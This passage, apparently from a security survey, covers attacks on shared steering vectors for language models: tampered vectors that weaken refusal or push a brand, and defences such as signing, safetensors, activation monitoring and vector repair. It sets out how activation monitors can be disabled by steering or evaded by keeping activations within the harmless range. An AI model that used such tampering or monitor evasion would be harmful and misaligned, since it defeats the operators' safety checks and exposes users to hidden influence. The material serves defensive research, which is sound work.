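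The Coalition for Secure AI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (CoSAI, 2025) describes three kinds of signed claim. An integrity claim is about a file's exact contents, a provenance claim is about how it was made, and a property claim might give its score on a test. CoSAI recommends signing a single list of the hashes of all the files that belong together. It advises users to verify the signature after downloading the files and again just before loading them. In June 2025, the Open Source Security Foundation released a standard format for signing models (OpenSSF, 2025).

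CoSAI notes that the same approach can cover datasets and other files. For a steering vector, the signed list should include the vector, the example texts, the layer and the coefficient, because Hewitt's experiments showed that changing a vector's strength can change which behaviour it produces.

A valid signature shows that the file is the one its signer released, but not that the signer is honest or the vector is safe. If a signed claim turns out to be false, users can stop trusting the signer, but this is a weak penalty for someone anonymous who can open another account.

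A provenance claim can be correct and still be misleading. In Aidakhmetov's study, the user can recalculate the vector from the supplied texts and confirm that it matches, which proves that the vector came from those texts. But the problem is in the texts themselves, so this check doesn't detect it.

### Files that can't run code

Pickle is Python's usual format for saving objects. A pickle file can contain instructions that Python carries out while loading it, so loading a malicious file can let an attacker run programs on the user's computer. Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning* advises users to load files only from people and organisations they trust, and the site shows which outside functions a pickle file would import. According to Hugging Face's *Malware Scanning*, the site also runs a malware scanner on every file.

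Since version 2.6, PyTorch's loading function has by default allowed only the functions needed for plain numerical data and a few basic types, according to PyTorch's *Serialization semantics*. A file can still overload the computer, and PyTorch warns that memory errors may still be possible. Users can also turn the restriction off to open older files. How exposed a steering library is to malicious files therefore depends partly on which version of PyTorch it uses and how it calls the loading function.

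A safer option is the safetensors format, which has no place for instructions. Each file consists of a short header and raw numbers, and PyTorch's *Safetensors* states that loading one can't run code. Hugging Face created the format to replace pickle for sharing models, and it became a PyTorch Foundation project in April 2026, as Hugging Face's *Safetensors is Joining the PyTorch Foundation* (2026) reports.

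These measures protect the computer but not the model's behaviour. A vector that weakens refusal is just as effective in a safetensors file, and it contains no malicious code for a malware scanner to detect. But the format stores the vector as plain numbers, which can't contain a rule such as "add this vector only when the user mentions cars". If the library adds the vector at a fixed strength, the addition is the same for every prompt.

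Even when a steering vector is applied to every prompt, its visible effect may depend on the prompt. A vector that weakens refusal changes the activations when someone asks for a pancake recipe, but the model wasn't going to refuse that request anyway. Harmful requests can therefore trigger the visible effect even though the file contains no instruction to check for them.

### Restricted access and activation logs

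A library could accept only the vector's numbers, a layer and a strength from the person sharing it, and do the addition itself. That person's code would then never run inside the model, so it couldn't read other layers or open the user's files. Some existing tools come close to this. The llama.cpp option loads a file of numbers, and adding a new kind of hook to vLLM-Lens requires editing its source code. The vLLM-Lens documentation describes this restriction as a loss of flexibility in exchange for speed, but it could also make the software safer.

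A limit on vector length would stop only crude attacks. In seven of Aidakhmetov's eight tests, the altered vectors were between 0.96 and 1.20 times as long as the unaltered ones. A limit low enough to reject them would also reject many ordinary vectors.

Logs would let an operator find out afterwards what the software added. Recording every activation for a 300-token answer would take about 79 MB, for a model with 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per activation, at two bytes per number. A practical log could instead record each vector's hash, layer and strength, and how much the residual stream changed. The tools for this exist, since vLLM-Lens and the similar library *vLLM Hook* can both read activations and steer.

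The log has to measure changes to the activations independently, because a malicious plugin could leave an addition out of its own reports. A monitor could compare the output of one layer with the input the next layer receives, and any difference would be an addition made in between. A plugin with full access to the program could tamper with this monitor too, so logging works best when plugins have restricted access.

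### What four checks reveal

A steering vector can be stored in the code that runs the model, in a vector file, or in the weights. Each check covers some of these places better than others.

| Check | Addition in runtime code | Addition in a vector file | Addition in the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight hash | Finds nothing | Finds nothing | Finds any change from a trusted original |
| File inspection | Finds the hook if someone reads the code closely | Finds executable code, but not what the numbers do | Finds which weights changed, if the original is available |
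| Ordinary behavioural tests | Find the effect if a test prompt brings it out | Find the effect if a test prompt brings it out | Find the effect if a test prompt brings it out |
| Activation monitoring | Can find the shift while the hook is active | Can find the shift while the vector is in use | Can find a triggered shift, but only when the trigger occurs |

A user can detect any change to a model's weights by comparing their hash with that of a trustworthy original, even if the change has the same effect as a steering vector. The comparison won't reveal steering through a hook or a vector file, which leaves the weights untouched. It also won't reveal a hidden change that the developer made before releasing the model, because the official hash will have been computed from the changed weights.

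**File inspection.** A user who has the example texts can also inspect them. Aidakhmetov and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 look for harmful texts and signs of tampering. It flagged only 17 of the 960 altered texts, although it flagged all 128 harmful requests and none of the 128 harmless ones in a control set. Almost all the altered texts were harmless when read individually, and the effect came from the average of their activations.

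One useful check on a shared steering vector is its cosine similarity with directions that matter for safety, such as the refusal direction. Tools for interpreting unknown directions can also suggest what the vector does.

A user whose behavioural tests check only the declared effect will usually be satisfied with a tampered vector. In Aidakhmetov's tests, tampering changed how often models showed the declared property by at most 11 percentage points, and the largest changes were improvements. The main exception was a vector for writing in lower case on a small Gemma model. It worked only 14% of the time even without tampering, so a careful user would probably have rejected it.

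Sending harmful requests would have exposed the problem quickly. The altered vectors produced attack success rates of 20–55%, whereas the unaltered versions stayed below 11% in seven of the eight tests. If the true rate is 20%, the model has only about a 1% chance of refusing all of 20 different harmful requests. This test is easy to run, but someone who downloads a vector for Spanish may not think of it.

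A hidden commercial purpose is harder to guess. On an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, Yan's plugin raised the refusal rate on safety-related questions from 84% to 98%, so it would look like an improvement in a safety test. On neutral consumer questions, it also raised the share of answers that mentioned Coca-Cola from 27% to 98%. A user could detect this bias by comparing answers with and without the plugin on many unrelated subjects.

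Even large tests can miss rare triggers. If a trigger occurs in one prompt out of 100,000, a test with 10,000 random prompts has about a 90% chance of missing it. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) also assumes that an ordinary collection of prompts almost never contains the trigger. Its method compares the suspect model's activations with those of a public model assumed to be clean. It also uses a larger set of prompts for evaluation, which is likely to include some that resemble the trigger.

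**Activation monitoring** works well when the defender knows which direction to watch. *SteeringFrames* (2026) studies frames, which are small changes to the input that steer a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model for images and text. A monitor raised an alarm when the activation moved outside its usual range along a chosen direction, with a false-alarm rate of 5%. It caught 91–100% of steered prompts when it watched the direction the frame was meant to steer along, but typically only 6–49%, depending on the frame, when it watched a random direction. A frame of random noise of the same size set off the alarm on at most 7% of prompts, so the monitor was responding to the steering rather than to any change in the input.

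A 5% false-alarm rate is manageable if a vector affects every prompt, because the monitor will then raise an alarm nearly every time. It is a bigger problem if the vector only has an effect when a rare trigger is present. Suppose the trigger appears in 10 of 10,000 prompts and the monitor catches all 10. It will also raise about 500 false alarms, so only about 2% of its alarms will be real.

Steering can also disable a monitor. In the same Qwen model, the refusal direction normally separated harmful from harmless requests with a score of 0.99, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing. With a frame that made the model compliant, the score fell to 0.55. An operator who used this direction to spot harmful requests would miss many of them while the frame was active.

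According to *Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot* (2026), this is a general weakness of monitors that compare activations with those of harmless prompts at a single layer. An attacker can avoid detection by keeping the activations within the harmless range, and repeating the check at every token doesn't help if the activations looked harmless from the start. One example is AlphaSteer, a defence that pushes a model towards refusal when its activations leave the harmless range. Attackers who supplied the beginning of the model's reply still succeeded against it 50% of the time on both models tested.

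Fonseca Rivera and Africa showed that models can learn to report when they are being steered, but the trained models missed most vectors that pointed in unfamiliar directions. It is simpler for an operator to switch off any hooks and vector files and compare the model's activations and answers with and without them. Checking a change in the weights this way requires the original model.

### Repairing a vector and filtering the additions

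If a vector's hidden effect is to weaken refusal, a user can remove the refusal direction from the vector before adding it. Aidakhmetov and colleagues tried this on their altered vectors and measured how much of the lost safety it restored:

share recovered = (attack success with the altered vector − attack success with the repaired vector) / (attack success with the altered vector − attack success with the honest vector)

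On average, the repair removed about 82% of the difference in attack success rate between the altered and honest vectors. For example, if the honest vector gives a rate of 4% and the altered one gives 55%, the repair would reduce the rate to about 13%. It changed how often the model showed the declared property by at most 9 percentage points. It also had little effect on most of the honest vectors, so a user could apply it to every downloaded vector without first deciding which look suspicious.

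The same repair worked much less well on the accidental side effects that Li and colleagues studied, probably because the two sets of vectors weakened refusal in different ways. Aidakhmetov's altered vectors had average cosines of 0.22–0.59 with the direction that suppresses refusal, compared with at most 0.10 in absolute value for the unaltered vectors. Removing that overlap removed most of the weakening. In Li's vectors, most of the weakening seems to have come from something other than this overlap.

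A hosting site could also reject vectors that overlap too much with this direction. Aidakhmetov and colleagues tested such a limit for only one property and one model, an 8-billion-parameter Llama. Vectors altered to stay within the limit kept at most 9% of the extra attack success. However, the experiments with autoencoder features showed that vectors with low overlap can weaken refusal too. None of the models in the study had more than 8 billion parameters.

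Removing the refusal direction also can't repair a vector that promotes a brand, because the vector's effect has little to do with refusal. To defend against such vectors, Yan and colleagues designed a filter that runs with the model and suppresses unusual additions to its activations. They report that it reduced the attack success rate by 80%. A plugin that succeeded 97.8% of the time would still succeed about 20% of the time if that reduction is relative, or about 18% of the time if it is in percentage points.

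This result is weaker evidence than the 82%, because Yan and colleagues don't break it down by model or brand. They also don't report how often the filter blocks useful steering. Declared steering vectors are also additions to the activations, so a filter that blocked all additions would stop every attack but make steering impossible.

Users can avoid much of the risk by making their own vectors. They can compute a difference of means in a few minutes from texts they have written or generated themselves. They then don't have to trust a stranger's vector or texts, but they still have to trust the library, and the vector can still have accidental side effects.

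### Whether the attacker already controls the system

One could object that anyone able to install a hook already controls the system. They could replace the model, rewrite the system prompt, or edit the answers before anyone reads them, so steering adds little to what they can already do.

This is true of the company that runs a model and of an intruder with full access to its servers. Signatures and logs don't protect against them either, because both can skip the signature check and delete the logs. The company's customers lack the information to tell whether it steers the model. If the company publishes the hash of its weights, an independent auditor can confirm that it uses the original model, but can't tell from the hash whether the company also steers it.

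The objection doesn't apply to a shared vector, because its creator needs no access to anyone else's computer. The user installs the hook, and the creator only chooses the numbers the hook adds. If the file is in a safe format, the creator can't run code on the user's computer, but can still influence what the model recommends or refuses. The user may then expose other people to this influence, for example by using the steered model in a shopping assistant.

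Signatures, restricted access and tests of downloaded vectors therefore help mainly when people share vector files. Customers need a different safeguard against a dishonest operator, such as an outside auditor who can inspect the running system.

### Demonstrations and known incidents

The steering vector attacks described here are all laboratory demonstrations. Aidakhmetov's and Yan's teams tested vectors they had made themselves, and neither team reports finding a malicious one in circulation. There seems to be no publicly documented case of a shared steering vector harming someone.

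The documented incidents involve malicious code. *Some Models Pose Security Risk* describes a since-deleted Hugging Face model whose pickle file tried to give a remote computer control of the user's machine. The model apparently came from a South Korean research network, so it may have been the work of security researchers. CyberScoop's *Hugging Face platform continues to be plagued by vulnerable pickles* reports on two other uploads. The engineer who examined them thought they were probably tests of a new method. He also said that Hugging Face's scanner checks pickle files against a list of dangerous functions.

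Other cases were clearly hostile. PyTorch's *BC-Breaking Change*, which announced a safer loading default, cites an intern at ByteDance who had attacked the company's computing clusters. Sharif's draft, submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, mentions that in March 2026 attackers compromised a Python package with 97 million monthly downloads to intercept login credentials for AI services.

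These incidents show that people attack the channels used to share steering files, but they are little evidence of how often anyone hides an effect in a vector's numbers, because running code on someone's computer is more useful to most criminals than changing what a chatbot recommends. The absence of known cases is not strong evidence that there are none, since none of the eight audited libraries monitors what a vector does to the model.
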